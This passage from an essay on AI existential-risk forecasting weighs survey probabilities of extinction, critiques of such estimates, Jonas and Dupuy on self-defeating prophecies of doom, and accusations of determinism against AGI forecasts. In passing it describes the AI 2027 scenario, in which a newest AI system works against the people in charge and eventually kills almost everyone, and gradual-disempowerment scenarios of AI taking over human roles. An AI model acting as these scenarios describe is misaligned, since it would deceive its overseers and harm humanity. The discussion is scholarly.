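| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 10% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Published 2026 | Adapted from the AI Impacts question | 40–60% |

Individual estimates vary even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton came close to agreeing with both Knight and Savage when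 the BBC asked him about such a figure that month. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and then that 10% seemed not unreasonable, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using the estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should ignore such estimates. They accept that forecasters can in principle assign probabilities to unique events. But they object that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can supply one for these estimates. A forecaster could try to justify a probability using past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

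Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend fitted to them would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but only for the technology we have now.

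Theory can provide a probability for an asteroid catastrophe. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". We might trust a forecaster's judgement if she had a good record, but they argue that we can't tell from her record on ordinary questions whether she exaggerates tiny risks. One standard score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance and she says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. If the event doesn't happen, her error lowers her score by only about 0.01 points.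 If she gives 60% instead of 70% to an ordinary event that does happen, her score is about 0.15 points lower, a loss fifteen times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than someone who always gives the correct probability.

The calculation is correct for total scores across questions of every kind, but there are quicker tests. If a forecaster gave 1% on 500 unrelated questions and none of the events happened, we could be fairly sure her estimates were too high, because there would be less than a 1% chance of that result if they were accurate. The argument is much stronger for extinction, because there aren't 500 similar questions and, if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that had ruled it out.

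They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is reasonable, but it isn't enough to work out how far to lower an estimate. People also don't always understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her own estimate was only 15%.

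Bareis and colleagues think that numbers add authority as well as information. Calculated probabilities were very common in the papers they reviewed, and they argue that these make speculation seem objective and turn the people who produce them into experts on the future. Zapata Clavería had already made this complaint about risk assessment in general, arguing that when everyone is equally ignorant, experts who assign probabilities also establish their own right to manage the danger. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. That is a fair demand to make of the steps in a forecast, such as whether an AI system could get a laboratory to make a virus. But as an objection to the final probability, it applies equally to a claim that the probability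 is zero.

### The forecasters' answer

Molly Hickman's reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends forecasting. She works for Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, and previously worked for the institute that ran the tournament. Her main point is a version of the Bayesian reply. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". These are also claims about likelihood, and words are easier to misunderstand than numbers. When an American intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases for likelihood meant to them, their answers differed widely.

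Numbers also let people check one another's reasoning, as Hickman's own example inadvertently shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, so his present estimate should be at least ten times what he says it is. Nobody could have found this mistake if he had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry him.

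Her best evidence that forecasters can handle unusual events is the Metaculus forecasts of the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a crowd can do well on a question that divides informed people. The forecasts are weaker evidence about AI, because states have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters could watch troops gather on the border.

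Hickman suggests that we should trust people more about extinction if they have been right about the pace of AI progress, which we can check. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of nearer events, but they doubt that success with those makes someone more reliable about extinction. Both views have some merit, because someone who is surprised by each new AI system probably understands the subject poorly, but a person could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

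Rodriguez, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, quotes a more modest defence from Karger, who led the tournament research. He says that policy disagreements in such a complicated field are harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. This seems right even if the probabilities are poor. The tournament showed that two groups of informed people disagreed by a factor of about eight, which nobody could have learned from verbal descriptions of the risk.

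Dupuy, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody can calculate the odds of disaster, but they draw opposite conclusions. Dupuy thinks we should act as though disaster were coming, while Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict AI development. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if we can't tell how large the risk is, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Not knowing the odds is therefore not enough to justify either policy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to limit other people's freedom have to make the case for it. That is a political principle, which one could hold whatever the odds were. Someone who thinks the public should not have to bear a danger it never agreed to could put the burden of proof on the companies instead.

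Another reader asked what forecasters assume people will do. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes, but AI would not exist without human activity, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business. The reader concluded that an overall probability of doom is useless. A better solution is to ask for a conditional forecast, which the Harvard survey partly did by adding "unimpeded" to its question. Even a rough estimate of the risk if nobody intervenes is more useful to a government than a precise average over everything governments might do.

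How much the disagreement matters depends on the policy. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units and some measure would halve the chance of it. The measure is worth about 2 units on the superforecasters' median, 15 on the AI experts' median, and 50 at the 10% that Hubinger and Hinton mention. It is worth taking on all three estimates if its drawbacks amount to 1 unit, and on none if they amount to 100. The disagreement affects the decision only when the drawbacks fall between about 2 and 50 units. The figure of 1,000 is also a choice. People who count all the generations that would never be born might make it a million, and then even the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify almost any measure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping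 the development of the most advanced systems. They could agree on that without agreeing on a probability, as long as each of them thought the danger justified it.

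## Predicting a catastrophe in order to prevent it

A forecast of a disaster that people are causing can change what they do, and therefore whether the disaster happens. Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy think the main reason to make such a forecast is to prevent the disaster. But a forecast that succeeds in this turns out to be false, and people who understand this may stop taking it seriously.

### Jonas's heuristics of fear

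Jonas (1903–1993) was a student of Heidegger and a friend of Anders. His main book on technology, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, appeared in German in 1979. Its central rule is to act so that the effects of your actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. To follow this rule, we need to know which of our actions threaten that life, and Jonas thought fear was a better guide to this than hope. He called this use of fear to discover threats a "heuristics of fear".

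The fear Jonas had in mind takes effort, because hardly anyone fears for people who will live in three hundred years as naturally as they would fear a lion. He therefore thought we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology, and another to let what we imagine affect us. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *Heurystyka strachu* that such fear can teach us what matters, because we recognise something's importance when we perceive that it is at stake.

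Jonas added that when good and bad prognoses conflict and the stakes are ultimate, the bad prognosis should weigh more. He gave three reasons. First, large changes to something complicated that already works are more likely to damage it than to improve it. Second, technical developments gather momentum, so people are freer at the first step than at later ones. The third reason was moral. Jonas held that nobody may risk the existence of humanity, however great the possible benefit, even though a person may risk his own life.

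This moral reason separates Jonas from anyone who decides by averages. Suppose a technology has a 99.9% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, which counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Its average value is about 99 units, so a cost-benefit analyst would approve it. Jonas would forbid it whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 1%.

Jonas's rule gives no answer when every option could end in extinction. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that rockets able to push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it. If we build them, someone might misuse them, and if we don't, an asteroid might hit us. We can choose only by comparing how likely each disaster is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

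### The prophet who hopes to be wrong

Jonas thought that people should not mock a prophet of doom when the doom fails to arrive. Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes him as saying of alarmists, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The abstract of Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped to become "a Cassandra in reverse". Cassandra foresaw the fall of Troy and nobody believed her, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe him so that his prophecies would prove untrue.

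Dupuy retells a parable by Anders about such a prophet. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody believes in. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only the bereaved may wear, and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and when they ask when, he says "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today, because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to mourn them. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

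*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, defends Jonas by arguing that his predictions have a practical purpose, so calling doomsayers one-sided misses the point. This describes his aim fairly, but the same argument could excuse any failed prophecy. A prophet whose prediction fails deserves credit only if people acted on the warning and so reduced the danger, as happened with the ozone layer.

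The British novelist C. P. Snow fails this test. According to Dupuy's *The War That Must Not Occur*, Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. The world's stock of warheads instead nearly doubled during the 1960s and the war did not come, so his prediction was wrong.

But if a community has a good record of heeding its prophets, people have less reason to act on the next prophecy, because they expect others to deal with it. Noah's neighbours may each leave the ark to the carpenter. If enough of them do, the flood drowns everyone, and the prophecy comes true because people trusted that such prophecies don't.

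### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a prediction that comes true because people act on it. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank can't pay its depositors makes them all rush to withdraw their money, which leaves the bank unable to pay. A self-defeating prediction fails because people act on it, like a forecast of heavy traffic that leads drivers to stay at home.

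*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the difference by distinguishing two types of people. "Trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, do what they expect most others to do. "Hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it, do the opposite. A warning of disaster can therefore have opposite effects on different groups. If a city announces that its reservoir may run dry, some residents will stop watering their lawns and others will rush to store water before their neighbours do.

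People don't need free will to defeat a prediction. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of an automatic fire-control system that obeys only natural laws. A computer calculates that a missile will miss its target, sends it a correction, and the missile hits. The first calculation led to the correction that made it false, though nobody chose anything. A self-defeating prediction is therefore no evidence against causal determinism, and a critic who hopes her warning will prevent what it predicts need not take a view on free will.

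### A forecast that allows for its own effects

For a time, some economists thought it might be impossible to publish accurate predictions of social events. A forecaster who expects people to react to her forecast can adjust it, but they will then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

Suppose that an announcement that a disaster has probability *p* leads people to take precautions, so that the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6*p*. (The figures are invented.)

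| Announced probability | True probability after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% |

Suppose a disaster has an 80% probability if nobody expects it, and each percentage point of risk a forecaster announces lowers the true probability by 0.6 points. If she announces 80%, the true probability falls to 32%, but if she announces 32% instead, people relax and it rises to about 61%. The only correct announcement is 50%, the solution to *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Mathematicians call this a fixed point because putting 0.5 into the formula gives 0.5 back.

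Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that such a point exists under quite general conditions. They considered a market in which the price *p* depends on the price *P* that a forecaster announces, so that *p* = *R*(*P*), and showed that some announcement satisfies *P* = *R*(*P*) if *R* is continuous and bounded. The case of a single probability can be shown on a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side. People's reaction is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it has no jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

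If the curve has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government takes strong measures if the announced probability of disaster is at least 50%, and does nothing otherwise. If those measures cut the true probability from 80% to 10%, every possible announcement is wrong. This seriously limits forecasts of disaster, because governments often do either a great deal or nothing.

A forecaster who keeps correcting her forecast may never reach the fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani complained in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood their theorem on this point. In the first example, repeated corrections do approach 50%. But if the true probability were 1 − *p*, a forecaster who started at 80% would move to 20%, then back to 80%, and so on for ever, even though a forecast of 50% would be correct.

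The forecaster can find the correct figure without trial and error only if she knows how people will react. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this includes knowing how much people will believe her, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster discovers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

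The more recent *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) is more encouraging. It shows that accurate prediction is always possible, however much the predictions influence events. To see how this could be true, suppose there are many governments like the one that acts only at 50%, and a forecaster announces slightly less than 50% to four in every seven and exactly 50% to the other three. Disaster then strikes 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, which is half of all the governments. Her forecasts of about 50% are right on average, though wrong for each government. This kind of accuracy is of little use for a disaster that could happen only once.

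Being correct may also conflict with preventing the disaster. If the forecaster honestly predicts a 50% chance of disaster, the chance will be 50%, but if she falsely announces that disaster is certain, it will fall to 20%. A forecaster who cares only about saving lives might therefore exaggerate. But if people realize that the chance is really 20% when she says "certain", they will take only the precautions that suit a 20% risk, and the true chance will be 68%, higher than if she had been honest.

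### Projected time

Dupuy wants people to fear a catastrophe as much as if it were certain, without anyone deceiving them. He thinks their idea of time prevents this. He calls it "occurring time", and in it the future is a tree whose branches are the things that might happen. Jonas's paradox is then easy to solve, because a prophet's warning is a conditional forecast. It describes the branch that people will reach if they carry on as they are, and it is still true of that branch if they change course.

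This would satisfy most logicians but not Dupuy, because a catastrophe that is merely possible may also not happen, and he thinks that people who know this will lack the motivation to prevent it. He therefore proposes another way of thinking about time, "projected time", in which we imagine looking back after the catastrophe has happened. Guggenberger (2017) writes in *Enlightened Doomsaying* that we would then inevitably ask what we could have done to prevent it.

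1. Treat the future as fixed, just as the past is. Anything that never happens was never possible.
2. The future still depends on the present, because people bring it about by what they do.
3. What people do depends on the future they expect, so present and future determine each other in a loop.
4. To predict correctly, look for a future that people will bring about if they expect it. This is the loop's fixed point.

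Dupuy's best example of such a prediction is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, who ran the state planning office in the early 1960s. The planners used research and consultation to produce a picture of the future that people wanted and found credible enough to act on. If steelmakers expect carmakers to expand, they build new mills, and if carmakers expect plenty of steel, they build new factories, so both expectations come true.

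A catastrophe can't be a fixed point in this simple way. If everyone expects it and acts effectively, it doesn't happen, so there is no future catastrophe to look back from. The same problem arises in Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for predicted murders that the arrests then prevent. A future without catastrophe is not a fixed point either, since people who expected to be safe would do nothing to prevent one. Prevention in the ordinary sense doesn't exist in projected time, because it requires an event that could have happened but didn't, and projected time has no unrealized possibilities.

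Dupuy's solution is to leave a small flaw in the loop. He says people should picture a future catastrophic enough to repel them and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He calls the probability of the accident ε, the letter mathematicians use for a very small number. This chance of failure keeps the catastrophe part of the future, so it frightens people into averting it with probability 1 − ε. If ε were exactly zero, they would have nothing to fear and so no reason to act. Dupuy insists that the fixed future includes both the catastrophe, as an accident, and its absence, rather than splitting into two branches. He compares this to a particle in quantum mechanics that is in two states at once.

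Much of this follows from the earlier example without any new idea of time. Let the true probability be 0.8 − *kp*, or zero if that is negative, where *k* measures how strongly people react to a warning. The only correct forecast is then

*p* = 0.8 ÷ (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 0.6, the probability of disaster is 50%, as before. It falls to 10% with *k* = 7 and to 1% with *k* = 79. It never reaches zero, because people who expected no disaster would take no precautions, and the probability would return to 80%. So a small remaining danger can keep people careful in ordinary branching time too.

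Dupuy could answer that *k* will be small unless people regard the catastrophe as their fate. That is a psychological claim that evidence could support or refute. His metaphysics might then be a useful way of thinking even if it describes time poorly.

*Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (Dupuy, 2022) gives another reason to keep the catastrophe in mind, using a story from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor in thick fog doesn't know if he is crossing a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the more reason he has to think he is on an ocean. If the chance that a crossing takes more than *t* days is 1/*t*², then after ten days he should expect ten more, and after thirty days thirty more. He therefore expects the longest remaining journey just before the shore comes into view. Dupuy thinks that Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment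 fraud, was in the same position, since each year he wasn't caught gave him more reason to expect another. Someone who kept the end in mind would be less surprised by it. But the story depends on how the sizes of the lakes vary. If they were all about the same size, the sailor would rightly expect the shore sooner with each day that passed, and we don't know which case resembles technology.

### Nuclear deterrence

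Dupuy's main test of projected time is nuclear deterrence. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy, 2021) discusses two reasons to think that deterrence can't work. One is that a country that has suffered a first strike would only bring on its own destruction by retaliating, so a rational enemy shouldn't believe its threat. The other is that criminal law deters people partly because they see some offenders punished, but nobody could learn from a first nuclear exchange in this way.

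Some strategists answered that nuclear weapons deter merely by existing, whatever anyone threatens. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1973 that deterrence works well partly because people fear it may fail, and so "one does not tempt fate". Dupuy thinks this makes sense only in projected time. In his account, leaders avoid nuclear war because it is already in their future as an accident, and they succeed because the accident is very unlikely.

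Dupuy concludes that deterrence can be rational but that merely possessing nuclear weapons is a "moral abomination". A government usually defends its threat to kill millions by saying that it makes the threat so that it never has to carry it out. But projected time has no unrealised possibilities, so the threat and the killing are no longer separate, and a state with the means to kill a billion people has already, "as it were", killed them.

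Brodie's remark has a simpler explanation. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, described threats that leave something to chance. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units if a limited war stayed limited and lose 1,000 if it escalated. The attacker should expect a net loss if the chance of escalation is above about 1%. The war could escalate even if nobody would choose to retaliate, because officers may panic or misread a radar screen. Fear of an accident can therefore deter an attack in ordinary time, with ordinary probabilities. Dupuy reports that American and Russian strategists reason in much this way.

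Dupuy admits that the historical record can't settle whether deterrence has worked, and recalls that Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, attributed the world's survival to luck. In a letter to the journal Inference, a critic called Dupuy's account largely "divorced from theory, history, and reality", and disputed his claim that deterrence requires leaders to appear irrational.

A more practical danger is that expecting war can cause it. A leader who believes that an enemy is certain to attack has a strong reason to attack first. Dupuy discusses this at length and calls it "retaliation in advance". Yet he also argues that in the nuclear age people have to treat every alert from an early-warning system as though it were true. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was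 a false alarm and told his superiors so. Dupuy presumably wants leaders who expect war to do everything possible to avoid it, not to launch. But a commander who believes that missiles will land in twenty minutes may launch anyway, so treating a catastrophe as certain is safe only when it leads people to try to prevent it.

### Projected time and determinism

Projected time treats the future as fixed but still dependent on what people do. It is therefore not fatalism, though an accuser might think it proves the charge of determinism. Dupuy writes that the future's necessity "in no way amounts to fatalism" and that we may be able to postpone the catastrophe for ever. His position is much like Chrysippus's reply to the lazy argument.

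Dupuy also claims that a fixed future is compatible with free will. He thinks people commit a fallacy when they infer from their freedom that statements about their future choices are not yet true or false. If the statement "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is true today, then John will pay, but it doesn't follow that he has to, because his decision is what makes the statement true.

This is a good argument, but it supports less of Dupuy's view than he believes. He also holds that whatever never happens was never possible, a view that goes back to the Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus. On this view, if John pays, he could never have kept the money. Many philosophers think that acting freely requires the ability to do otherwise, so they would say that John isn't free. Dupuy answers that an event can still fail to happen until it happens, and that it becomes something that was always necessary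 only by happening. This preserves John's freedom until tomorrow, but it is then unclear in what sense the future was fixed today.

Projected time is a way of reasoning about the future, not a form of technological determinism. It has no implications for whether technology follows its own logic or fixes how society changes, and it applies equally well to subjects other than technology, such as a marriage. Dupuy makes a similar distinction when he denies that his account of deterrence is a "sociological theory" like Ellul's, which he interprets as claiming that people will inevitably use any tool that exists.

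Some of Dupuy's other remarks do sound determinist. He writes that leaders in a nuclear crisis come to resemble marionettes that violence controls by its own laws, and that owning a firearm is almost like giving up one's free will. These claims about the social effects of weapons need their own evidence. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is evidence against the first, since Kennedy and Khrushchev each made concessions and stepped back. But someone could reject both claims and still find it useful to look back from an imagined catastrophe.

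### Three objections and what a defender can answer

Zapata Clavería's first objection, that Dupuy turns uncertainty into false certainty, applies if people believe the catastrophe will come. A defender can reply that they only have to imagine it. Many companies use an exercise called a premortem, in which a team assumes its project has failed and each member writes down why. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington reported that people produced more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to happen. The additional reasons are not necessarily better, but the finding gives some support to Dupuy's view of how people think. A team can also run the exercise once for a flood and again for a fire, which avoids Zapata Clavería's worry that people will see only one danger.

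The exercise becomes dangerous when people base decisions on its assumption. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice-President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. A government that applied this rule to every 1% danger would soon run out of money and allies, and some of its responses would create new dangers. Dupuy recommends concentrating on the worst outcome whatever "the degree of its future necessity", a phrase he uses to avoid speaking of probability. But anyone with a limited budget has to know which degrees are greater, and that is close to estimating probabilities.

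Second, Zapata Clavería objects that Dupuy leaves no room for democratic decisions. If reason alone shows that a catastrophe is coming and that some technology has to stop, neither citizens nor experts have anything to add. He compares Dupuy's philosopher to Plato's, who has seen the truth outside the cave and returns to educate the people still watching shadows. A defender of Dupuy can point out that Noah has no power over anyone and relies on persuasion, and that the carpenter comes of his own accord. The French planners also consulted people, though mainly officials, employers and unions.

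This answers the objection to the prophet's method, but only part of the objection to his authority. Jonas wondered whether a well-informed tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy. A defender can reject that suggestion and still use the heuristics of fear to decide what to argue for in public. People would then vote on whether the prophet was right, and they might vote against him.

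The third objection is that Jonas and Dupuy replace real fear with a constructed one. Zapata Clavería thinks that people are afraid because they believe something valuable is in danger, and that they learn from this fear what to protect. Nobody becomes afraid by concluding that fear would be useful. Jonas would accept much of this, because he wanted people to imagine the danger until they felt it. Spontaneous fear is also an unreliable guide. Zapata Clavería himself explains that people judge a danger greater when they can easily recall an example, so after seeing an accident like Fukushima on television, they fear similar technology, but only for some days or months. They can't recall an example of a slow danger that has never happened.

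There is some evidence that deliberate appeals to fear can work. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour modestly on average, and more so if they included advice on what to do. Most of these messages concerned matters such as health, where the person warned is also the person in danger. It is uncertain whether such messages would work as well for a danger to people who aren't yet born.

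### Virilio on broadcast fear

Virilio accepted that technology is heading for a great accident but distrusted the fear of it. In Zapata Clavería's account, he thought that newspapers and radio first made people's opinions more alike by giving them the same things to read and hear, and that live television then did the same to their emotions. When everyone watches the same disaster at the same moment, they feel the same panic before they have time to think, and a government can use that panic to direct them. Virilio called this the administration of fear. His example was the attack on the World Trade Center in September 2001. He argued that the constantly repeated images of it helped win public support for the invasion of Iraq.

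The example supports part of his argument. Most Americans supported the invasion in March 2003, and their government had warned them repeatedly about weapons that inspectors later failed to find. But people in France and Germany had also watched the towers fall, and large majorities there opposed the war, so the images didn't determine how people would react. A frightened public gives its leaders an opportunity, and what follows depends on the leaders and on whether anyone contradicts them.

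Virilio also thought that fear speeds up the technology that causes it, because frightened people demand a technical remedy and never question the idea of progress. Dupuy describes something similar among investors, following an argument by the financier Peter Thiel. Suppose an investor privately thinks capitalism has only a 10% chance of surviving, and that a certain share will be worth $100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. On average the share is worth $10, but he pays nearly $100 because he ignores the cases where capitalism fails, since money would be useless to him then. Enough investors like him would create a bubble that looked like great optimism but was caused by fear. Dupuy admits that this is conjecture, but he takes it as a reason to think about catastrophe openly, because people who push the thought aside still act on it.

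Jonas and Virilio disagree less than they seem to. Jonas wanted people to work at imagining a distant danger, whereas Virilio objected to panic that reaches them without any effort. Virilio himself presented pictures of industrial and technological disasters in an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier in Paris. Zapata Clavería argues that the exhibition did not do what Virilio criticised, because gallery visitors, unlike television viewers, have time to reflect. He also thinks Virilio was too quick to dismiss public fear, some of which comes from knowledge and experience. People who live beside a chemical plant, for example, may have learned to fear it from the smell and their neighbours' illnesses rather than from television.

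## Whether AI forecasts assume that development cannot be steered

Jonas and Dupuy predicted disasters in the hope of preventing them. People who forecast the development of AI usually just want to estimate when AI systems will be able to do certain things. Critics still accuse them of determinism, because predicting a date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) seems to ignore the possibility that people will decide not to build it. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how the forecaster arrived at the date.

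### Where human choice enters a forecast

Some forecasters plot a measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates, fit a line, and extend it a year or two into the future. The chart doesn't show decisions, but each point exists because a company chose to pay for a better system. Forecasters who extend the line expect companies to keep making similar choices.

Other forecasters survey experts. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and tells them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answer was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. Both dates depend on that assumption, though news reports rarely mention it. The assumption is also vague. A world war would presumably count as a disruption, but a treaty limiting the size of AI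 systems might not, so two researchers with identical beliefs could interpret the assumption differently and give different dates.

A third method is to write a scenario. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company month by month as it automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Late in 2027, the people in charge find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they continue and the AI eventually kills almost everyone, and in the other, they slow down and humanity survives. Before the split, the characters behave much as a determinist would expect, but the outcome depends on their decision whether to slow down.

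### The determinism charge against forecasters

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists". Weak transformationalists think this is likely. Strong ones think it is inevitable, so the charge of determinism fits them well. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, was an early strong transformationalist. He wrote in 1983 that we could be surer of the coming "singularity" than of the technical process that would produce it. Fisher and Severini also place Sam Altman in the strong group. In 2021 he described the future that AI would bring as "unstoppable".

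It is harder to apply to weak transformationalists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose forecast is conditional on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. But Fisher and Severini suspect that the expert surveys he relied on in *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the older belief back into his forecast. Only 31% of those invited to the main survey answered, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that its organisers had run. If those people already believed in the singularity, the survey may have made their belief look like independent evidence.

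The survey's results partly show how much the choice of experts matters. Attendees of a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The choice of experts therefore moved the date by about ten years, but the most-cited researchers still expected human-level AI within their students' lifetimes. Their answers may also be unrepresentative, since only 29 of the 100 researchers responded.

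The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes this criticism more broadly. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that people who talk about AGI assume that technology "ever progresses inevitably". They say these people first present AGI as a speculative possibility but soon treat it as a given, which then constrains every other policy choice. They think governments should treat AGI as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others".

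One of their examples comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that business can go on as usual only if current trends in AI training and computing "effectively grind to a halt". This is weak evidence of determinism, because MacAskill and Moorhouse name the trends that would have to stop, and a government could stop some of them. It better supports the milder complaint that people who concentrate on preparing for something may neglect to ask whether to allow it.

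Academic papers on extinction from AI give the charge more support. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed mentioned the political climate, investment, chips, data or server farms that any future AI would depend on. Most authors treated AI as an agent that simply becomes more capable. The reviewers use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for the habit of starting with "if such a machine were possible" and soon discussing the machine as though it were on its way. Among the exceptions, David Thorstad discussed physical limits on making chips smaller, and Alexey Turchin linked the chance of a breakthrough to the number of people working on AI, and so to funding.

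Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024. Most forecasting groups publish on their own websites, and *AI 2027* did not exist yet, so their review is better evidence about academic writing on extinction than about the forecasts politicians are likely to read.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of "gradual disempowerment" assume development cannot be steered. In these scenarios, people lose control of the economy, culture and the state little by little as AI takes over their roles. He objects that every feedback loop in them makes things worse. In a real society, he argues, people would organise, strike, vote and riot, and countries with different institutions would develop differently. He even expects the belief that AGI is near to cause upheaval before AGI exists, which might prevent it from being developed.

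His historical examples support him unevenly. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, failed to keep the machines out. The farm labourers of the Swing Riots of the 1830s did better. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička also reports that Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, whose paper he criticises, explain the lack of resistance by arguing that security services equipped with AI would suppress a revolt. This claim about power may be wrong, but critics have to answer it with evidence. Jedlička does not make the same complaint about *AI 2027*. He thinks its conflict between America and China "may be closer to reality".

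### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Most arguments about AI trends now refer to a chart from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*),

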